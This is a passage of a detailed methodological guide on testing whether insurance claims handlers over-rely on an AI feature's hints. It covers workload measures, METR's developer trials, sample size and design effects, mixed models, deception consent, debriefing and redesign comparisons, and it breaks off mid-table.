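Two versions of a feature can take equally long to use and still differ in how tiring they are. The usual way to measure this is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland based it on ratings of ten possible factors in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations. After a task, people rate six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration. In the original version, each person also weights the scales by their contribution to the workload. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) notes that researchers now commonly skip the weights, which take time to collect and have no clear benefit.

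A single total can hide what matters. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites this criticism, and it is easy to see with two invented versions of the claims feature:

| | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Effort | Performance (high = poor) | Frustration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 70 | 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 15 | 35 |
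| Version 2 | 30 | 5 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 35 |

Handlers using version 1 are thinking hard. Those using version 2 feel rushed and annoyed, which might lead them to skip checks. The team should therefore report all six scales.

Matthews (2019) suggests that the ratings may describe how people see themselves and be only loosely related to how they process the task. When Padmakumar and colleagues put developers under time pressure, for instance, the ratings barely changed (3.63 with one hour and 3.56 with four). A low workload rating can also mean that people accepted every hint, which takes very little work. The questionnaire is useful for finding out whether a check is so irritating that people will try to get around it, but it can't show whether the check saves time.

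### METR's trial with experienced developers

People's impressions of how much time they save are even less reliable, as Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in the trial that produced the screen recordings. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 real tasks in large open-source software projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the tasks took about two hours each.

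The trial had five steps:

1. The developer listed tasks that needed doing anyway, such as fixing a reported bug.
2. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. If so, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
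4. The developer did the work and submitted it for the project's usual review.
5. The developer reported the minutes spent before the review and the minutes spent afterwards on changes the reviewer had asked for.

This is close to the time needed to reach a correct result, because these projects have high standards and work that passes review rarely contains mistakes. For the few tasks that never passed review, the researchers estimated the time spent after review as the average for the same condition. Other ways of estimating it gave similar results.

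Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI were slightly harder, according to forecasts made before random assignment, and the analysis corrected for this.

| | Expected or measured change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
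| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers misjudged the time AI saved them, although they were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), and the trial's main result is itself based on the minutes they reported. To estimate the time saved, a developer who has just spent 119 minutes on a task with AI must imagine how long it would have taken without. Someone who believes that AI cut the time by 20% is imagining about 149 minutes, when the measured effect implies 100. Reporting the 119 minutes accurately would not reveal this error. An insurer that asks handlers how much time the feature saves them is asking for the same kind of guess, so it needs an unaided condition.

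The slowdown is a poor guide to other work or to today's tools. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and the AI's unreliability all contributed to it. They cautioned that people working on small new projects might well be faster with AI.

### Repeating the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than in the first trial, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

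Developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Some were less likely to finish a task if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. This had already happened to some extent in the first trial, as one participant recalls in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*.

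METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and tasks that participants cannot choose. The insurer's test already fixes the claims, so handlers can't hold back those they want help with. Handlers can still drop out before the unaided session, so the team should get their agreement to both sessions before assigning them to groups, and report who left and when.

METR has also tried methods that take fewer resources. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked about both speed and the value of the work, since people with AI may take on quick jobs they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR's *Exploratory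 transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of AI sessions to estimate that seven employees completed the tasks in those sessions about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain, partly because people use AI for only some of their work.

### Activity and finished work

Counting output avoids having to guess how much time was saved, but the count has to come from late enough in the process. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have become part of the product.

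Ten months after the order, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI, but cannot tell how much of the rest came from AI. The changes did not get smaller, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work did not rise.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Given the growth in volume, this implies that roughly nine times as many pull requests a month had no human review. Automated reviews took over much of the work. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that reversals are a crude measure that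 misses many defects. The company may have saved time by cutting unnecessary checks, or it may have put off rework until later, and its count of pull requests would be the same either way.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for much of it.

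Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several stages. They compared more than 100,000 developers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. For tools that write and edit code alongside the developer, the increases were:

| Stage | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 109% |
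| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Software releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 180% and releases by 30% across all the types of tool they studied. New apps became more common in three of the four app stores they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in the stores where the researchers could measure it. They think the bottleneck had become people, who still had to review, test and release the code. For app use, they cannot rule out that users had no more attention to give.

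The study was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they are getting busier. When the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, they found a 23% increase in commits. That is far below the increase for AI tools but about the same as the increase in releases, so the small gains at the end of the process are less certain than the large ones at the start.

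For the insurer, the number of hints accepted or claims decided per hour measures activity, whereas a claim is finished work only if the department does not have to reopen it.

### When a forced check pays for itself

Suppose the insurer considers a forced check, in which the program accepts a decision only after the handler has opened the relevant page of the policy and confirmed what it says. In the test, this adds two minutes to every claim and lowers the share of faulty hints that handlers accept from 55% to 30%. (These figures are invented; a later section looks at the evidence on whether such checks work.)

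Each additional fault caught avoids 60 minutes of rework but takes seven more minutes now, a saving of 53 minutes. Let *e* be the fault rate. The check saves time if:

*e* × (0.55 − 0.30) × 53 > 2

The break-even fault rate is therefore 2 / (0.25 × 53), or about 15%. (The earlier break-even rate, for accuracy, concerned whether to use the feature at all.)

At the feature's actual fault rate of 10%, the check takes more time than it saves. On 10,000 claims a month, handlers would spend 20,000 minutes on it and catch 250 more faults, which would save 13,250 minutes. The net loss is 6,750 minutes, or about 112 hours a month. The check would, however, cut the miss rate from 55% to 30%, below the 35% that the managers promised the board.

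Whether that is worth paying depends on the harm a wrong decision does beyond the rework, such as leaving a customer without a car for a month. Morey and colleagues draw a similar contrast between METR's result and their own field: a slowdown in software development can eat into profits, while worse performance in safety-critical work can cost lives. If *H* is the value of the harm, expressed in minutes of a handler's time, the break-even rate becomes 2 / (0.25 × (53 + *H*)). At an assumed cost of £40 per hour of a handler's time:

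| Harm per wrong decision beyond rework | In handler time | Break-even fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 15% |
| £18 | 27 minutes | 10% |
| £71 | 107 minutes | 5% |
| £231 | 347 minutes | 2% |

At the actual fault rate of 10%, the check is worth its cost if the insurer values the harm of a wrong decision at more than £18.

The calculation so far assumes that every wrong decision is discovered. If half of them never are, the average rework avoided falls to 30 minutes and the saving to 23, which raises the break-even rate for time alone to 35%. Counting only time therefore makes the check look least worthwhile when customers don't notice that the insurer has wrongly refused their claims, even though those customers never get their money. If each of them loses £900, the average harm is £450 per wrong decision, and including it lowers the break-even rate to about 1%.

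The result also depends on how the check affects handlers' response to correct hints. At the 10% fault rate, if the check makes handlers suspicious enough to reject 12.2% of correct hints instead of 10%, the extra work and rework cancel all the time saved by catching faults. The break-even rate for time alone also depends on the estimated reduction of 25 percentage points. If the test shows only that the reduction is between 15 and 35 points, the break-even rate could be anywhere from 11% to 25%.

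## Choosing the sample, running the sessions and analysing the results

A team might have handlers decide more claims to narrow an estimate as wide as 15 to 35 points, but this helps only if the extra claims include more faulty hints, preferably different ones.

### Counting the faulty hints

Suppose 25 handlers each decide 20 claims with the feature. (Rotating the task sets and faults evenly takes 20 or 40 handlers, but 25 keeps the arithmetic simple.) Of the 500 decisions, 400 come after a correct hint. The insurer can estimate how often handlers accept faulty hints only from the other 100, four per handler.

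Even these 100 are worth less than answers from 100 different people. A trusting handler tends to accept several faulty hints and a sceptical one to reject several, so a second answer from the same person adds less than an answer from someone new. Medical researchers have the same problem when they sample several patients from each doctor's practice. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the usual correction, the design effect:

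design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of faulty hints per handler and *ρ* is the correlation between answers from the same handler. With *m* = 4 and an assumed *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, so the 100 trials are worth about 62 independent ones (100 / 1.6). If handlers accept 55% of the faulty hints, the 95% confidence interval is:

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 62.5), or about 43% to 67%

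Treating the trials as independent would give 45% to 65%, which is too narrow. The error grows quickly when each person sees more faults:

| Handlers | Faulty hints each | Design effect | Effective trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 45% to 65% |
| 50 | 2 | 1.2 | 83 | 44% to 66% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.6 | 62 | 43% to 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.8 | 36 | 39% to 71% |

*Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that, in the extreme case, everyone in a cluster is identical, so there is no advantage in measuring more than one of them. At a correlation of 0.2, the 25 handlers provide the equivalent of at most 125 independent trials (25 / 0.2), however many faulty hints they see.

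### Why four faults cannot speak for all faults

The design effect accounts for differences between people, but the coding study showed that some faults are also much easier to catch than others. If the insurer showed all its handlers the same four faults and two of them were easy, every handler would seem better at catching faults than they are, and recruiting more handlers would not reveal the problem.

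A rough formula takes both kinds of difference into account. Suppose that differences between handlers make up 20% of the variation in the answers and differences between faults another 20%. Then:

effective trials = 1 / (0.2 / handlers + 0.2 / faults + 0.6 / trials)

| Handlers | Different faults | Faulty trials | Effective trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 16 | 30% to 80% |
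| 250 | 4 | 1,000 | 19 | 33% to 77% |
| 25 | 40 | 100 | 53 | 42% to 68% |
| 250 | 40 | 1,000 | 156 | 47% to 63% |

With only four faults, using ten times as many handlers barely narrows the interval. *Power contours* (2019) describes the same problem in psychology experiments, where the number of test items limits the chance of detecting an effect even with an infinite number of participants. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) gives figures for one effect in online experiments on speech. With 90 items, 45 participants gave a better than 80% chance of detecting it. Reaching that chance with 40 items took 55 to 60 participants, and with 20 items the chance stayed below 60% even with 96 participants.

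The most efficient way to cover many faults is to give different ones to different people, as the insurer's rotation does. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a pool of 30 decision tasks and gave each participant ten at random. The researchers took the whole pool from an earlier study, so they could not pick tasks likely to produce the result they expected.

The team can also use these formulas to plan the size of the test. If the true acceptance rate for faulty hints is 25% and the insurer wants the whole interval below its limit of 35%, a test with 60 handlers and 40 faults has about a 60% chance of achieving that. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 200 handlers with the same 40 faults, or about 80 handlers with 80 faults. Showing that the rate is above the limit can take far fewer handlers. If handlers accept 55% of faulty hints, the lower end of the interval is already above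 35% with 25 handlers and 40 faults.

Many studies of AI advice calculate how many participants they need without considering how many tasks each person does. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), for example, arrived at 244 participants from a standard formula for comparing four groups. Simulation can take the number of tasks into account. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to a pilot with 57 people, put in the effects it aimed to detect, and simulated results for 100 to 500 participants. With 300, it would detect those effects more than 80% of the time. The insurer can do the same with its pilot, varying the number of faults as well as the number of handlers.

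### When nobody accepts the fault

If no handler makes any of the errors serious enough to stop the release, the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which is absurd. The rule of three gives a sensible upper limit:

upper limit ≈ 3 / *n*

The rule comes from finding the highest true error rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials, (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, is still 5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications, and stated it for samples of more than 30 cases.

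A small test can find a serious error, but showing that the error is rare takes many more trials. Even with no misses in 100 independent trials, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 independent trials without a miss. The insurer's trials are not independent, because each handler sees four faulty hints. With a design effect of 1.6, the insurer would need about 480 trials, or 120 handlers, and more if it used only a few different faults.

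### A model with both people and claims

To analyse the main test, the team can use a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the effect of the hints while allowing for better and worse handlers and for easier and harder claims. Let *p* be the chance that a particular handler decides a particular claim correctly:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × right hint + *β*₂ × faulty hint + *u* + *v*

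The left side is the log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero. "Right hint" and "faulty hint" are each 1 if the handler saw that kind of hint and 0 otherwise. The term *u* is how much better or worse this handler is than average, and *v* is how much easier or harder this claim is.

With the invented accuracy figures of 70% unaided, 90% with right hints and 45% with faulty ones, *β*₀ is 0.85, *β*₁ is 1.35 and *β*₂ is −1.05 for an average handler on an average claim. For a handler one unit better than average, the log-odds of a correct decision with a faulty hint rise from −0.20 to 0.80, and the probability rises from 45% to 69%. If the claim is also one unit harder than average, the probability returns to 45%.

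Both *u* and *v* are random effects, which means that the model treats the handlers and claims in the test as samples from larger groups. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains the reason with logic puzzles: researchers want to learn about all puzzles of a kind, not only the ones they happened to use. A fuller model lets the effect of a faulty hint vary too, because some handlers are more suspicious and some faults more misleading. (Statisticians call these varying effects random slopes.)

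*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that leaving out the random effect for claims can push the rate of false positives towards 100% as participants are added. This happens because a larger sample measures the peculiarities of the chosen claims more precisely, and the model wrongly attributes them to the treatment.

The insurer's pass mark is a percentage, so the team has to convert the results from log-odds to percentages. It should calculate the predicted accuracy for each handler and claim and then average these predictions, because the figure for an average handler on an average claim generally differs from the average across all handlers and claims.

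### Registering the plan and reporting subgroups

An analyst who has seen the results can choose which model to fit, whom to exclude and which handlers to compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites a project in which independent analysts reanalysed data from published social and behavioural research. They reached the same conclusion as the original study in 74% of cases but came close to its estimate in only 34%. If an insurer has set a limit of 35%, a difference between estimates could decide whether the feature passes.

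Preregistration means depositing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should contain the pass marks, the formula for the miss rate, the model, the exclusion rules, the subgroups and the stopping rule. A company that wants to keep its feature secret can deposit the plan with someone outside the product team. If the team later departs from the plan, it should report the change and the reason.

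The guidelines also recommend a threshold of *p* < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for claims of a new effect of AI. By the usual formula, that requires about 70% more participants. This is reasonable for claims about AI in general, but the insurer is deciding on one feature and can keep the 95% interval it chose beforehand. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

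Comparing subgroups takes more people than teams tend to expect. If 25 handlers divide about equally into new and experienced staff, the 95% interval for the gap between them extends about 25 percentage points either way, twice as far as the interval for the overall rate. Measuring the gap as precisely as the overall rate would therefore take four times as many handlers, the same multiple that the guidelines suggest. The insurer should name one or two subgroups in advance and report the gap with its interval. If one group passes the threshold and the other doesn't, that alone doesn't show that the groups differ.

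### What to tell people about the AI's accuracy

The insurer's feature is right on 90% of claims in daily use but only 80% in the main test, and this difference can change whether a handler should follow its hints. A handler who gets 85% of claims right alone, and cannot tell from the file whether a given hint is correct, should follow the hints in daily use but trust their own judgement in the test.

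*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers who judge people against an ideal decision must give them enough information to identify it. The miss rate does not depend on that information, because it only records whether a mistake got through. But to claim that handlers relied on the AI too much given what they knew, the team has to consider what it told them.

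A statement such as "In tests on last year's claims, the feature was right 90% of the time" is true both at release and in the test. The team can add that the claims in the session may differ. Every participant should get the same wording, because changing the stated accuracy changed people's results in the face-matching experiment. If the released product will carry a general notice that AI can make mistakes, the test should include it too, although *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found only weak and mixed effects of such warnings.

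### Practice, pay and time

Handlers should practise on two or three claims that don't appear in the test, so that an early mistake is due to the hint and not to an unfamiliar button. They can then answer a couple of questions to show that they understand the task. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants had to answer two such questions before each task and got both right at the first attempt 90.7% of the time.

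Paying for accuracy makes people try harder, but possibly harder than they do at work. The incentive can also be weaker than it seems. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* paid five pence for each correct decision on ten loan applications, with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Someone who accepted all the advice would earn about 35 pence on average, and someone who made no mistakes would earn 50, so careful checking was worth at most about 15 pence.

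The insurer can pay handlers their normal wage and keep their normal targets. If their bonus usually depends on how many claims they close, a test that rewards only accuracy will make them look more careful than they are at work.

Handlers should also have as much time as they would on the job. The managers' promise is about handlers working at their usual pace, and developers in the Offloading Score study relied more on AI when they had less time. An unaided claim takes about six minutes, so each session of 20 claims should last about two hours. A countdown for every claim would add pressure that the job doesn't have.

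### Four experiments on feedback

Telling handlers how they are doing after each claim would change the result, though they will want to know and it may seem fair to tell them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and answered again. The researchers assigned the adviser an answer to argue for, right or wrong.

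The first four conversations gave the adviser a record. Depending on the group, it was right in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer. The table gives the share of people who then switched to the adviser's answer:

| | Shown the right answers? | Adviser right all four times | Right twice | Wrong all four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
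| Experiment 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3 (420 students), conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| Experiment 4 (263 adults), AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

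In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. People who saw the right answer after each conversation relied less on an adviser with a bad record. Those who did not see it relied as much on an adviser that had been wrong four times as on one that had always been right.

Because the two experiments took place at different times, the third assigned feedback at random. It also used a harder test of persuasion. The fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser was always wrong. Again, the adviser's record affected only people who had seen the right answers. The gap without feedback (38% against 48%) could easily be due to chance. The fourth experiment gave everyone feedback, so it can't show whether feedback is necessary, but it does show that a good record helped an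 AI adviser more than a human one.

People without feedback still noticed some of the adviser's errors. When the adviser argued against their view in the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted 81% of the true answers but only 48% of the false ones. Even so, they did not trust the adviser less afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

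The experiments have limits as a model of claims handling. Most participants were students who earned nothing extra for right answers, and they encountered the adviser only five times. An adviser that is always wrong is far worse than any feature a company would release. The groups in the second experiment were small enough that a true difference of ten points could have gone unnoticed. But the pattern appeared again in the third experiment, which used random assignment and a different choice of question.

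In the third experiment, people accepted the unreliable adviser's last false answer 21% of the time with feedback and 48% without it. Handlers seldom learn the right answers at work, so a test with feedback could produce a pass that would not hold in daily use. This is the insurer's main reason to withhold the right answers until the test is over.

Feedback could also have the opposite effect. After the adviser had been right four times, 67% of people with feedback gave up a correct answer they had been confident about, compared with 38% of those without it. The researchers did not set out to test this comparison, but it suggests that confirming a run of correct hints may make handlers less careful with the next faulty one.

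The team also has to check for unintended feedback. A running bonus total reveals the right answer after every claim, and so does a program that doesn't let handlers close a wrongly decided claim. If handlers get regular reports on reopened claims at work, the insurer can give such a report to a separate group between two sessions and compare the results.

### Consent to being misled

Testers can't tell handlers which hints are faulty, but they can ask them beforehand whether they agree to take part without knowing. The US federal rules in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) cover research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate, and exempt certain harmless experiments on behaviour. According to Oregon State University's *benign behavioral interventions*, an experiment that deceives people about its nature or purpose is exempt only if they have agreed in advance to being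 unaware or misled.

These rules would not normally apply to a British insurer testing its own product, but they are a sensible standard. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) also requires that the study involve no more than minimal risk, that no method without deception would work, and that researchers not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. For employees, that includes whether their manager will see their score. The insurer should keep individual results from managers and have handlers recruited by someone other than their own manager.

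Brown University considers it sufficient for many studies to say that some parts will be explained only at the end. The insurer's briefing could read:

> You will decide 20 claims with a new feature and 20 without it. The feature sometimes makes mistakes, and the final decision is yours, as it is at work. We will explain some parts of the study only after it has ended. Your managers will not see your individual results. You can stop at any time without giving a reason.

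Such honesty may put handlers on their guard, but similar statements did not prevent over-reliance in a study by Jones and colleagues. They told participants on the consent form that the study involved some deception, and instructed them to think critically because the adviser might not always be correct. In the second experiment, about nine in ten still switched to the adviser's answer. Every group received these statements, so some effect cannot be ruled out.

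### Debriefing

After the test, the team should tell handlers which hints were faulty, what the right answers were and why it could not say so earlier. Jones and colleagues gave each participant a full list of the questions with the correct answers. Correcting the errors matters even more at the insurer, because a handler who has accepted a false statement about a policy rule might apply it to a real customer the next day.

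Under the American Psychological Association's standard, quoted in Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, researchers should explain the deception to participants, preferably at the end of each person's participation. They may wait until they have finished collecting data, and they must let participants withdraw their data. Handlers who share an office will talk, so the insurer has a good reason to delay the explanation, but it should then run all the sessions within a few days. In the meantime, it can keep the test claims out of live work and correct any false rule before a handler goes back to similar claims.

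Before explaining anything, the team should ask each handler what they thought the study was about and whether anything seemed odd. Once handlers know about the faults, many will feel that they had suspected them all along.

### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop at a fixed number of handlers. If the true miss rate is exactly at the 35% limit, a team that calculates one 95% interval at the end will wrongly conclude that the rate is below the limit about 2.5% of the time. If the team checks five times along the way and stops at the first favourable result, the chance of this error rises to about 7%. A team that wants to check early needs to plan the number of checks and use a wider interval at each.

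The study may continue until it has a set number of usable participants, because this stopping rule doesn't depend on whether the results are favourable. It should also stop if the test breaks down, for example if the program starts to flag the planted dates. The main analysis should then exclude handlers who saw the warnings.

### Signs of a failed session

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Handlers check every document from the first claim, take longer than they do unaided and reject more and more right hints | They are hunting for planted faults |
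| Handlers catch more faults each day than the previous day's group did | Earlier participants have told them about the faults |
| Handlers in the unaided condition copy claims into a chatbot | The baseline is no longer unaided |
| One condition loses many more participants than another | The remaining groups are no longer comparable |
| Decisions arrive faster than anyone could read the claim | Handlers are not trying, or they trust the hints completely |
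| Almost everyone catches one fault within seconds | The screen or the wording gives it away |

Hunting is the hardest to recognise, because it looks like excellent oversight. The team can compare handlers in the main test with the five it told to look for each fault. If those in the main test catch nearly as many faults and reject far more than the expected 10% of right hints, they are probably hunting. Their answers to the question about the study's purpose can support this conclusion. Handlers who guessed the purpose should stay in the main analysis unless the plan says otherwise, and the team can report the miss rate with and without them.

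Online participants may cheat as well as guess. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) discarded 53 of its 293 submissions, 18 because participants had failed comprehension checks and 35 because they had broken the rules, for instance by trying to access the solutions stored behind the web page. The answer key should therefore never be on the participant's computer.

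Excluding more people from one condition than another can bias the comparison, even if each exclusion is justified. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), many more people failed the attention checks without AI support than with it, and the researchers stopped assigning people fully at random in order to keep the groups balanced. If only the most diligent people remain in the unaided group, its results look too good and the benefit of the AI looks too small. The insurer should report how many people it excluded from each condition and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

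Exclusion rules must not remove the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Jones and colleagues dropped people who failed easy check questions, consulted outside sources or took less than five seconds per question on average in the opening survey, before they met the adviser. The insurer can likewise judge effort on the unaided claims. If it instead dropped three of the 25 handlers because they quickly accepted all four faulty hints, the over-reliance rate would fall from 55% to 49% (43 of 88). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* raises the concern that low-effort answers from crowd workers may hide how people rely on AI. But a claims handler who accepts every hint without reading may do the same at work, and the managers' promise covers that handler too.

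## Using the test to compare designs

Suppose the insurer's handlers accept 55% of the faulty hints in the main test, with a 95% interval from 43% to 67%. The managers had promised no more than 35%, so they must either withdraw the promise or change the feature and test it again.

### Redesign and retest

Suppose the log shows that most handlers who missed a fault never opened the policy, and the team decides to display the relevant page next to the hint. The team should change nothing else, because if it also added a warning and the miss rate fell, it would not know whether the feature needed both.

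The first experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* made two changes from an earlier study at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Students steered a simulated ship past another one with advice from an automated aid, which recommended the wrong direction in four of 32 cases. In the earlier study, people had followed such an aid only 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. For the new experiment, the researchers made the aid take the rules of navigation into account and told participants beforehand that it did. People followed the advice more often and performed better. The researchers credit the explanation, but people may also have followed the aid more because its advice now agreed better with the rules they had just learned.

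The retest should include both the old and new designs, and the team should assign handlers to them at random. If the team compared the new design with last month's result, differences between the two groups of handlers could look like an effect of the redesign. A crossover, in which each handler uses both designs, would also be risky, because someone used to seeing the policy page may keep looking for it after it is gone.

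Both groups should get the same new faults. The handlers from the first test learned the old ones at the debriefing, and the designers know them too. A team that has watched people miss the wrong start date on claim A07 will be tempted to highlight start dates, which would help with A07 but not with a missing amendment. The new faults should keep the original mix of misapplied rules, omissions and false details.

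With four faulty hints per handler and the design effect of 1.6 from the earlier calculation, the team needs about 37 handlers per design for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 55% to 35%. Detecting a fall would show that the redesign helps, but the rate could still be above the limit. If the team instead tries five designs on 25 handlers each and none of them makes any difference, chance alone will make the best-scoring design look about seven points better than it is, on average. The team should therefore test that design again with new handlers and new faults.

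### Three results for every design

Here are invented results for the original feature and two redesigns:

| | Original | Red warning on every hint | Policy page next to the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty hints accepted | 55% | 30% | 32% |
| Right hints rejected | 10% | 35% | 9% |
| Minutes to first decision | 4.9 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Correct decisions at a 10% fault rate | 85.5% | 65.5% | 88.7% |

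The warning makes handlers slower and less accurate than they are without the feature, when they take six minutes and get 70% right. A team that looked only at the first row would miss this and choose the warning. Handlers who see it become suspicious of every hint, and *d′*, their ability to tell faulty hints from right ones, falls from 1.16 to 0.91. With the policy page on the screen, *d′* rises to 1.81.

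Real remedies can have the same flaw. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an online experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures. They answered alone, saw a language model's advice, and answered again. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer to the advice, highlighting its uncertain parts, and leaving its answer implicit. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some situations, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

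### Microsoft's framework for product teams

Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil (2025) wrote Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* to help teams choose a remedy. It covers features that base their output on a reliable source of data, as the insurer's feature does with policies. A team begins with questions about risk:

- What mistakes can the AI make, how often, and how hard are they to spot?
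- What happens if users accept them, and does the harm differ between uses?
- Which users are most likely to accept them? Possible reasons include little knowledge of AI, little experience of the task and high trust in AI.

The team also imagines the headline that a newspaper might print if users relied on the product too much. It then works towards three design goals: users should have a realistic idea of what the AI can do and how it fails, they should get a signal when they need to verify something, and verifying should be easy. The insurer could serve the first goal by stating the feature's error rate, the second by marking doubtful hints, and the third by showing the policy page next to the hint.

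Microsoft cautions that many remedies can backfire. Even a wrong explanation can make people trust an answer more, and so can the mere presence of sources. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* that teams must test remedies with users.

The framework's usability tests measure accuracy, time and satisfaction, but they don't have to include planted faults or score right and wrong outputs separately. Without planted faults, a test could easily miss a successful remedy. If 15 handlers each decide 20 claims at the natural fault rate of 10%, they see only 30 faulty hints between them. A remedy that cut the acceptance of faulty hints from 55% to 30% would raise overall accuracy by just 2.5 points, while the uncertainty in that accuracy would be at least four points either way. The framework is a good way to choose which remedies to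 try, and a faulty-hint test can then show whether they worked.

### Warnings about error

A warning is cheap, and it works if it leads people to check. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played clinicians who had to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, according to whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI labelled 60 pictures. It was wrong on ten, all with the same 60-to-40 mixture of colours, and right on the other 50. The table shows how often people misclassified the ten pictures:

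| | No information about errors | Informed about accuracy or errors | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (175 students) | 29% | 20% if told "80% correct"; 13% if told "20% wrong" | – |
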